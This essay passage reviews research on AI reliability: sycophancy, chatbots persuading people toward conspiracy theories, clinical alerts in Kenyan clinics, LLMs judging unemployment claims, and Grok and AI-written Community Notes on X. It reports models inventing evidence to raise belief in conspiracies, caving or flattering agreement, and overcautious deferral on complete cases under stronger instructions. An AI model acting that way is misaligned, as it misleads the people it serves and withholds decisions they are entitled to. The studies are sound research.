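Developers could stop a model from caving by training it never to change its answer, but it would then reject true corrections as well. Suppose a user mentions that a minister resigned yesterday, and the model replies that she is still in office. If the model is relying on training text that ended months ago, it has no evidence about whether she resigned yesterday. A model that can search the news should do so before it contradicts the user.

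Tests that start only from correct answers cannot detect this fault, and a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on them. *Room to Reconsider* therefore recommends that testers report how often models correct wrong answers as well as how often they abandon right ones.

A clinician quoted in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) described a similar problem with AI Consult. The clinician had prescribed injections for patients who could not keep any medicine down, and the program kept raising its most serious alert even after the clinician recorded the reason. Another user said the program needed updating with Kenyan guidelines.

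### Conversations about conspiracy theories

People may not believe a model's objection even when it is clear and correct. But in 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. People who talked to the model about an unrelated topic hardly changed their views, so the model's arguments seem to have caused the reduction.

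This was encouraging, but it left open whether the arguments worked because they were true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this by also telling models to argue for the theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, before and after a model argued either for or against it. In the first three experiments, an AI fact-checker classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true.

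| Model | Change after arguing against | Change after arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

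GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at arguing against them, unless the researchers told it to be accurate. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. Their trust in AI also rose more after a model had misled them than after it had argued against the theory, possibly because they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that supported a theory was also agreeing with them. Human raters may likewise reward agreement in training.

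When told to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 mostly refused. It argued against them in 62.5 per cent of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. The researchers tested all four newer models with their normal safeguards on, so safeguards can prevent this kind of persuasion, but most of these models' safeguards did not.

The instruction to be accurate worked partly because GPT-4o sometimes began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Some true statements still misled people. When standard GPT-4o argued for a theory, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points. A speaker can choose only the facts that look suspicious and leave out the ordinary explanation, and checking each claim separately will not reveal the omission.

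Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent for arguments in favour. After the newer models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory had much less effect on this willingness. The posts were mock ones, and participants only said whether they would share them.

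### Why persuasion is not evidence of truth

One participant was initially 49 per cent confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After a conversation in which GPT-4o invented evidence for the claim, the participant was 99 per cent confident. The researchers then revealed the deception, and after a second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims, the participant's confidence fell to 10 per cent.

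The final belief was much closer to the truth, but the same program had changed the person's mind both times within a short period. Someone who knew only that the program had convinced them could not tell which belief was right.

Being convinced is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely to happen when the claim is true. If a model can convince a listener equally well whether a claim is true or false, being convinced should not change the odds the listener gives it. The content of the argument can still be evidence if the listener checks it. For example, the trails behind aircraft are mostly condensed water, and anyone can look up the conditions in which they form and compare them with the weather. Costello and colleagues think people are vulnerable because they cannot check a stream of claims during a conversation. The models made about 35 claims per conversation.

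Participants all started out uncertain, so the results do not show how far a model could move committed believers or firm sceptics.

### Alerts in Nairobi clinics

Clinicians have a better opportunity to check, because the patient is in front of them. AI Consult runs in the clinics of Penda Health, a Kenyan company whose patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The version in Korom and colleagues' study used GPT-4o and worked as follows:

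1. When the clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the program sends the notes so far to the model.
2. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
3. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.
4. The clinician decides what to do. If the notes change, the model checks them again.

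Penda had set the thresholds carefully, because too many false alarms would have taught clinicians to ignore the program. In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. For the others, the model checked their notes but showed them nothing. The study covered 106 clinicians and nearly 40,000 visits. The table gives results for the main period, from 1 March to 18 April.

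| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9 to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 1.0 to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9 to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8 to 18.3% | 13.9 |

These are relative reductions. They imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35 to 29 per cent of visits and treatment errors from roughly 57 to 50 per cent.

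### Who decided what was an error

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only weakly on whether there was an error, with a kappa of 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. This was slightly lower than the agreement among the anaesthetists and surgeons who rated fitness for surgery. Random disagreement like this makes a real difference between the groups harder to detect, but would not normally create a false one.

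A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. By the end of the study, their median was about 600 characters, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. If two clinicians gave identical care, the one who recorded more of it could get a better rating. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and helped with the analysis.

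The physicians' ratings also allow a rough check of the alerts. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2 per cent of visits where the last alert about the diagnosis was red, and in 20.5 per cent where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68.1 and 33.6 per cent. Red alerts indicated a greater risk of error, but the physicians still found errors in about a third of the treatment plans whose last alert was green.

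At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits with AI Consult ended with at least one red alert unresolved, about the same as in the group that saw no alerts. Penda then made the program more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20 per cent with AI Consult and stayed at 40 per cent in the other group. The comparisons could have encouraged some clinicians to write whatever turned the alert green, but the physicians' ratings also improved more in this period.

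Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of the AI Consult group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40 per cent of the patients. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9 per cent) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3 per cent).

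### The randomised trial

A later trial at 16 Penda clinics measured patient outcomes more thoroughly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o, and 51 to ordinary care, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

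The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned the patients, and six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group the clinician was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent).

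Ordinary care did slightly better in those raw figures, but the two groups' patients were spread unevenly among the clinics. One clinic, for instance, had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that AI Consult multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The true effect could be a modest benefit or none. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and it had too few patients to confirm a smaller improvement.

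The quality of the notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. This agrees with the earlier study, but both studies judged care by what clinicians wrote, which is a weakness. Better decisions may also have little effect on how many patients are still ill after two weeks, because most patients with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician does.

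The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8 per cent of cases, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2 per cent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent.

The panel considered the clinician's decision about the advice justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians had rejected the advice completely in 232 of them, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions were to follow some or all of it. The trial offered no incentives to use the program, unlike Penda's earlier campaign. The sample contained only alerts that the AI had raised, so it does not show how many mistakes the AI missed.

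## Unemployment claims with missing facts

An official who decides benefit claims from written forms can ask for a missing fact, as a clinician can ask a patient, but first has to notice that it is missing. If the evidence is insufficient, the right decision is to abstain and say what else is needed.

Deciding without enough evidence can do great harm. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a program that Michigan introduced in 2013 to find fraudulent unemployment claims. It falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000.

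*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems notice when an unemployment claim lacks a fact they need. The researchers worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them access to its internal training materials.

### How a claim works

Unemployment insurance pays a temporary income to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. In Colorado, a claim goes through these steps:

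1. The worker submits a claim explaining how and why the job ended.
2. The department asks the former employer for details, and the employer may dispute the claim.
3. An official called an adjudicator checks whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and whether the worker was at fault.
4. If the two accounts conflict or leave something out, the adjudicator sends questions to one or both sides.
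5. The adjudicator decides, and either side can appeal to a judge.

The fourth step can take weeks, although a layoff that the employer doesn't dispute may need no questions at all.

The law makes certain facts decisive. *Beinor v. Industrial Claim Appeals Office*, a Colorado court decision, quotes a rule that a worker can lose benefits if a drug test shows an unprescribed controlled substance in the worker's system during working hours. The test must follow a legal requirement or a policy the employer had already put in writing, and a licensed or certified laboratory or medical facility must carry it out. If the file has no record of who did the test, the adjudicator cannot yet apply the rule, however clear the result was.

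### Removing facts from a case

Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions about Colorado law, most of them short descriptions of a claim. In 111, the description contained every fact needed for an answer. In the other 139, the researchers withheld between one and four critical facts, so the correct answer was "inconclusive". They could set the correct answers by knowing which facts the rules required, without finding out what really happened in a workplace.

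The researchers gave four AI systems the same statutes, regulations and official guidance. The first prompt was an ordinary request for a clear decision with reasons. The second had much stronger instructions to withhold a decision when facts were missing. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| System | Complete cases, ordinary prompt | Missing facts, ordinary prompt | Complete cases, stronger instructions | Missing facts, stronger instructions |
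|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the ordinary prompt, the four systems averaged 15 per cent on cases with missing facts, because they usually decided when they should have deferred. The best of them, GPT 5.2, got 54 per cent of all 250 questions right, while a program that always answered "inconclusive" would have got 56 per cent.

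This is partly because the ordinary prompt asked for a "clear determination" and did not mention that "inconclusive" was a possible answer. The 15 per cent is therefore what an official might get from a simple request, and the models could do better when told they could defer. All four systems also have newer successors.

The mistakes would have hurt many workers. Sonnet 4.5 refused benefits in 94 of the 139 cases with missing facts, though none contained a fact that disqualified the worker. Cases with only one missing fact were the hardest to recognise as incomplete. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each deferred in 7 per cent of them, while GPT 5.2 deferred in 70 per cent of those with four missing facts.

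### Too much caution

The stronger instructions told the models to check every deadline, threshold and legal requirement, and not to assume anything the description left out. GPT 5.2 then recognised 90 per cent of the incomplete cases, but its score on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 per cent.

One likely reason is that no description of a claim is complete. If an employer dismissed someone for arriving late ten times, the file probably won't show whether the office clock was accurate. A model that looks for gaps can nearly always find one, so it also has to judge which gaps could change the outcome. If it judges this badly, making it more cautious makes it defer more often in both kinds of case. The researchers had already removed one common source of false gaps by telling the models to assume that workers were available for work and had earned enough, unless the file showed otherwise.

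The other two models did not show the same clear loss. Gemini 3 lost two percentage points on complete cases, or about two questions, and Sonnet 4.5 gained six points. But Sonnet 4.5 still decided more than half of the cases it should have left open.

Afane and colleagues also tried five established methods for getting GPT 5.2 to reason more carefully, such as working step by step or having several copies debate. When they added explicit instructions to look for gaps, the model recognised 84 to 96 per cent of incomplete cases, depending on the method, but got only 50 to 74 per cent of complete ones right.

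### The evidence checklist

Their own procedure, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes the model look for gaps before it decides. If *R* is the set of legal requirements and *F* the set of facts in the claim, the gaps are

*G* = {*r* ∈ *R* : *F* does not satisfy *r*},

and the system should decide only if *G* is empty. Read literally, this formula also counts a requirement that the facts show to be unmet. An adjudicator has to keep the two apart, because a fact that rules out a claim is a reason to decide it, while a missing fact is a reason to wait.

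SPEC works in five stages, with separate runs of a language model (called agents) for the middle three:

1. A search collects the relevant passages of law, guidance and past cases, without drawing any conclusions.
2. The first agent turns these passages into a checklist.
3. The second agent compares each item with the claim. It either quotes the words that satisfy the item or marks the item as unaddressed, then judges whether each gap is critical.
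4. The third agent reviews this work and can overturn it, for example if the missing fact follows from something else in the claim.
5. If no critical gap remains, the system decides. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts it needs.

The agents accept each statement in the claim unless another statement contradicts it, and they do not treat silence as evidence for either side. If the worker and the employer disagree about a decisive fact, the agents treat that fact as missing.

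One of the paper's examples concerns a pay cut. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment (2019) lists an "unreasonable reduction in rate of pay" among the grounds for awarding benefits to a worker who is not at fault. In the example, an employer permanently cut a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour because of budget constraints, and the worker quit within a week. The usual local rate for the job was $32 to $38. Someone following SPEC's steps by hand might fill in the checklist like this:

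| Item | What the claim states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The worker objected to the new pay and did not accept it | The worker quit within a week | No objection mentioned, but the reviewer can infer one |
| Whether the cut applied to everyone in the same kind of job | Nothing | Critical gap |
| Whether similar workers accepted the cut | Nothing | Critical gap |
| The employer's finances and the state of the economy | "Budget constraints" | Incomplete |
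| Whether the worker lost only overtime or shift pay | The employer cut the hourly rate | Not relevant |

The new rate is $7 below the bottom of the local range, which suggests the cut was unreasonable. Under the official guidance, adjudicators should also consider whether the employer singled out this worker, so the verdict is "inconclusive" until the employer answers a question about the worker's colleagues. If nobody else took a cut, the adjudicator would probably award benefits. If the employer cut everyone's pay to avoid closing and the others accepted, the adjudicator might deny benefits.

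### How much the checklist helped

SPEC answered 89 per cent of the questions correctly, with the same score on complete and incomplete cases. It ran on Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 64 per cent overall with the stronger instructions. When one agent did the work of all three, the score was 78 per cent, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on having separate agents. Using separate agents added the other 11 points, perhaps because a model that reviews its own work in the same pass tends to repeat its mistakes.

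The same team designed the test cases and SPEC's rules, so the procedure may suit these cases better than others. Afane and colleagues expect SPEC's advantage to be larger in real use, because adjudicators in the study by Magesh and colleagues asked for more facts in 87 per cent of claims. That figure comes from eight adjudicators and a selected sample of cases in which the worker had quit, so it is not a rate for all claims. If 87 per cent of cases were incomplete, SPEC's lead over the systems with the ordinary prompt would grow. But GPT 5.2 with the stronger instructions would score about 87 per cent (0.87 × 90 + 0.13 × 68), cutting SPEC's lead over it from nine points to two. A program that deferred on every claim would also score 87 per cent.

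An inconclusive verdict is useful only if someone then obtains the missing fact. Magesh and colleagues tested a different AI tool, which drafted questions for adjudicators to send. All eight adjudicators found it useful, but it did not save a noticeable amount of time, and reviewers who did not know which questionnaires had been written with the tool showed no clear preference for those questionnaires. RegLab (2026), the Stanford group whose director co-wrote both papers, reports that Colorado's pilot keeps human judgement at the center of the task.

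### Knowing the law and applying it

All four systems were given the relevant law, so missing legal information does not explain their failures. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, found a similar difference between knowing rules and applying them. They gave three models the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The first part has 50 multiple-choice questions about the law. In the second, candidates write a judgment on an invented case and need at least 50 of 100 points to pass.

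| Model | Multiple choice | Judgment, marked by examiners | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 8 | 85 |

Claude's 40 per cent is misleadingly low because it ran out of time after 30 questions, 20 of which it answered correctly. The examiners gave every model 0 out of 30 points for its use of legal provisions in the judgment, while GPT-4o gave every model 28. Claude reached a largely correct result with contradictory reasoning, and GPT-4.1 discussed a problem that the case did not contain. The examiners may have been stricter because they knew that AI had written the judgments. All these models are also now old. Even so, GPT-4o rated Bielik's judgment almost as highly as the others, although it had the official answers.

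Karp and colleagues' system labelled allegations that lacked crucial facts "undecidable", so that it would not dismiss them as unfounded. But when a case did not mention a formal requirement, such as whether a representative had attached a power of attorney, the system assumed that it had been met. That assumption is sensible in an exam, where the person who wrote the case normally mentions any defect that matters. It would be risky with a real claim form, because workers often don't know which facts are legally important.

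### When someone has to decide

Adjudicators can't always wait for more facts. The employer may never reply, and a worker without income still has to pay rent. Suppose that wrongly refusing benefits does 3 units of harm, wrongly paying them does 1, and asking another question does 0.3 because of the delay but always reveals whether the worker is entitled. If *p* is the probability that the worker is entitled, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from paying now and 3*p* from refusing. The adjudicator should therefore pay if *p* is above 0.7, refuse if it is below 0.1, and ask if it is in between. If nobody can answer the question, paying does less expected harm than refusing whenever *p* is above 0.25.

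Courts usually rely on the burden of proof instead of setting such numbers for each case. This rule determines which side has to prove a fact. If that side fails, it loses on that point, even if the court never learns the truth. In *Sosa v. Industrial Claim Appeals Office*, a Colorado worker had lost benefits under the drug-test rule. The court held that disqualifying the worker was an error because the employer had not proved that the laboratory was licensed or certified.

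That ruling ended the dispute without establishing that the laboratory was unlicensed or that the worker had taken no drugs. A historian who later cited the case as evidence about the laboratory would be making a mistake, and so would an AI that learned facts from verdicts without allowing for the burden of proof.

SPEC's rule that missing information favours neither side is suitable while an adjudicator can still ask questions. In the final decision, a missing fact has to count against the side with the burden of proof. An AI that assists with that decision should therefore report what the evidence shows separately from who loses if the fact stays missing.

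Institutions can also disagree about whether they have enough evidence. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes an Indian dispute over a vehicle whose owner insured it on 19 December 2002 and reported it stolen on 23 December. The insurer claimed that the theft happened on 18 December, before the policy began. A district commission told the owner to go to a civil court instead. A state commission ordered the insurer to pay, and the national commission upheld the order because a court had accepted the police report supporting the owner. The district commission could decline to decide because another body could still hear the case.

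### Disputes without a statute

These results come from one agency's rules and from gaps that researchers made by deleting facts. Real files also contain vague statements and conflicting accounts. SPEC treats a conflict over a decisive fact as a reason to ask more questions, but if both sides repeat their stories, the adjudicator has to decide whom to believe. The test did not measure how well an AI makes that decision.

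A checklist also needs a source for its items. For unemployment claims, the items come from statutes and official guides. Some scientific questions have something close to such a list. For example, anyone reading a study of wine and heart attacks can check whether it separated lifelong abstainers from former drinkers. If the study doesn't report this, that is a critical gap.

The list is much harder to write when nobody knows which facts matter. In 1882, an astronomer could have checked every suggested cause of Mercury's unexplained drift and still missed the right one, because Einstein's theory did not exist yet. SPEC's success therefore supports using checklists where experts already agree on what they need to know, but it is little evidence about how well they would work elsewhere.

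Historians may find that the decisive document no longer exists and that there is nobody to ask. But they seldom have a deadline or a party waiting for payment, so they can leave a question open for as long as the evidence is missing. For example, they don't have to decide what Lescarbault saw crossing the Sun in 1859, if he saw anything.

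## Grok and Community Notes on X

A rumour on social media may reach millions of people in a day, and no statute lists the facts that would settle it. An adjudicator, by contrast, can wait weeks for an employer to answer a question about a missing fact. Users of X, the social network that Elon Musk bought in 2022, can ask Grok about a rumour. Grok is a chatbot from Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), and it replies in public, usually within about a minute. Users can also write a Community Note, a short correction with a link to a source. X shows the note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

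Grok can therefore give a wrong answer to anyone who asks, while a correct note may never appear.

### Questions to Grok

People usually ask Grok about a post by replying "@grok is this true?" or similar. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected a random tenth of such questions from January and February 2026. After excluding deleted posts and replies within conversations, they had 36,675 questions about 29,294 posts.

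Grok gave a plain verdict of true or false on 19,042 of these posts and judged 51.4 per cent of them true. If its verdicts are right, people who doubt a post enough to ask about it are wrong about half the time. Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20.0 per cent of all the posts for which the researchers recovered an answer, and declined to judge only 2.1 per cent.

The 51.4 per cent doesn't measure accuracy, since coin tosses would also label about half the posts true. As a check, Wack and Warren gave 600 sampled questions to Perplexity, an AI that searches the web. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones. That is much more agreement than chance would produce, but both systems may have used the same web pages and made the same mistakes.

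Only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers gave readers a named source or a link to check. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 per cent offered no evidence. The exact shares depend on how a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified the answers.

Contributors had written at least one Community Note on 15.6 per cent of the same posts, but X displayed a note on only 3.3 per cent. Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

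The figure is low partly because X's software does not display notes saying that a post is not misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on queried posts, and raters marked them "helpful" more often than the critical ones (60.6 per cent of ratings against 50.0). X says that it plans to change this. The rule explains only part of the gap, because even among the posts that Grok judged false, just 7.0 per cent had a displayed note.

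### Agreement with fact-checkers

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. An early version of the study used 100 posts. A later version, which Wack and Warren summarise, used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers, and tested Grok-3, a 2025 model.

| Version of the study | Grok and a fact-checker agreed | Two fact-checkers agreed |
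|---|---|---|
| 100 posts | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| 188 posts | 57.9% | 59.3% |

In the later version, Grok agreed with a fact-checker almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. It doesn't follow that Grok is about as accurate as a fact-checker or that it could hardly do better, even though people often treat agreement between human experts as a ceiling for a machine.

Suppose that every post is simply true or false, that each fact-checker is right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

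*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which equals 0.593 when *p* is about 0.72. A judge who was never wrong would agree with a fact-checker 72 per cent of the time, well above the supposed ceiling. On the same assumptions, Grok's 57.9 per cent would mean that it was right about 68 per cent of the time.

These assumptions are probably too simple. If Grok and the fact-checkers relied on the same mistaken news report, they would agree and all be wrong, so Grok's real accuracy could be lower than 68 per cent. The ratings also had at least one category between true and false. In the early version, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts they both rated. They gave opposite ratings, one true and the other false, on only 13.6 per cent, and differed by less on the remaining third. If fact-checkers also differ mostly by degrees, a figure of 59.3 per cent may reflect a vague scale more than factual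 errors, as with the anaesthetists' ratings of their patients.

An agreement rate also doesn't show how serious the disagreements are. If one fact-checker rates an exaggerated statistic "mixed" and another rates it "false," that lowers the rate as much as a chatbot mistaking a fake photograph for a real one.

The numbers are also uncertain. With 188 posts, a figure like 57.9 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, far more than the 1.4-point gap between Grok and the fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' own agreement fell by almost 5 points between the early and later versions of the paper. In the early version, Grok models reached through xAI's interface for developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, so a result for one model may not apply to another.

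The study shows that a single fact-checker's verdict is a weak reference standard for posts like these. A tester could learn more by looking separately at the posts where all three fact-checkers agreed. If Grok often disagreed with all three, its errors would be much harder to excuse.

### Before and after a correction

Fact-checkers take longer than a minute because they often have to find information that nobody has published. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how chatbots answer before that work is available. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Google's Gemini a neutral question about each claim just before publishing an article about it, and again afterward.

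In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of an aircraft's broken window as real. Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, giving a street name and a date in 2024.

The count depends on how many questions the reporters asked, so it is not an error rate. The test was also unusually hard. Full Fact chose widely circulating claims that it was about to debunk, and many of them concerned images.

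Models often did better after Full Fact published its article on a claim. Every model that had been wrong about the aircraft window then gave the right answer. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to change their answers about an AI-generated picture of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong. Grok also withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

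The companies objected to the method. OpenAI told Full Fact that testing through its developer interface did not reproduce normal use of ChatGPT, and that the reporters had supplied links to posts instead of the images. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But it did so after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. By then the website could draw on the published corrections, so the retest does not show how it would have answered a few days earlier.

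DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes similar trouble a year earlier. Its analysis of about 130,000 posts found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers in the first days of that war. Newer models may recognise fake images better, but they still lack sources to check claims against when nobody has reported on an event yet.

A chatbot that corrects itself by citing a fact-check helps the person asking, but a human traced the picture. Chatbots could even lead people to do less of this work. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how active Community Notes would have been without Grok. In the three months after X introduced the chatbot, requests for notes, notes written, ratings and the number of contributors all fell below the projection. Something else may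 have changed in the same months, so the comparison is weak evidence that Grok was the cause.

### The bridging algorithm

If X simply displayed the notes with the most votes, the larger political camp could decide what counts as a correction. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards a note when people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. Each rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" or 0 for "not helpful". As *Understanding Birdwatch*, a guide named after the system's original title, explains, the algorithm predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n* as

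*r* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is the average level of all ratings, and *i*ᵤ is higher for raters who are generous to every note. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note's helpfulness score, *i*ₙ, measures approval that viewpoint does not explain.

The algorithm searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without using any labels for raters' politics. People who keep approving the same notes end up with similar values of *f*ᵤ. In practice, negative values correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

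Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (*f*ᵤ = −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (*f*ᵤ = 1) judge two notes. All the raters are equally generous, so *i*ᵤ is 0, and μ is 0.5.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" among the 80 left-leaning raters | 95% | 70% |
| "Helpful" among the 20 right-leaning raters | 10% | 70% |
| "Helpful" among all raters | 78% | 70% |
| Viewpoint of the note, *f*ₙ | −0.425 | 0 |
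| Helpfulness score, *i*ₙ | 0.025 | 0.2 |

Note A gets more votes than Note B, but the formula attributes nearly all its support to viewpoint. For left-leaning raters it predicts 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.425 = 0.95, and for right-leaning raters 0.5 + 0.025 − 0.425 = 0.10. Note B has the higher score because left- and right-leaning raters like it equally. X displays notes whose score passes a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.1 it would show B and hide A.

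The calculation is the same whether note A is true or false. Dawid and Skene's method tries to identify raters who are often wrong, while the bridging algorithm only discounts agreement between people with similar views. This protects it when a whole camp accepts a false claim because it suits them, but not when both camps share an error, such as a popular belief about wine and the heart. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that, after allowing for ideology, the algorithm gives every rater equal influence, however careless.

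### Notes written by an AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that X supplied, their program did the following:

1. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence.
2. GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note. It declined for 29.0 per cent of the posts because they did not seem misleading, and for 6.9 per cent because the evidence was insufficient.
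3. GPT-5-mini wrote the note, and automatic checks rejected broken links and opinionated wording.

The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and the two sets together received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. X labels AI notes, so the raters could tell which notes an AI had written.

On the scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The advantage was nearly the same among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The AI notes received a higher average share of "helpful" ratings in all three groups, but the advantage was much smaller among right-leaning raters and disappeared among those who leaned strongly right.

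The AI notes nevertheless appeared on X less often.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Displayed | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rejected as "not helpful" | 1.12% | 4.13% |

Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. X gave AI programs a post only after enough users had flagged it as potentially misleading, while people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0 per cent of the human notes came before the AI's. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

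It does so through a penalty that pulls every note's score towards zero. In a simplified version, a note with *k* ratings gets the score

*i*ₙ = *kd*/(*k* + λ),

where *d* is the average approval that viewpoint and generosity do not explain, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Take two equally good notes with *d* = 0.4, and let λ be 10. With 22 ratings, the first scores 0.28. With 51 ratings, the second scores 0.33. If the threshold were 0.3, X would display only the second, although raters liked both equally. The penalty has a sensible purpose, because three friendly ratings should not be enough to publish a note.

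To remove the effect of timing, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored slightly higher, averaging 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes. The share that would have passed the threshold was 2.40 per cent for AI notes and 1.89 per cent for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Both shares are low because this method leaves each note with few ratings. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal in 71.0 per cent of cases, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4 per cent of the rest.

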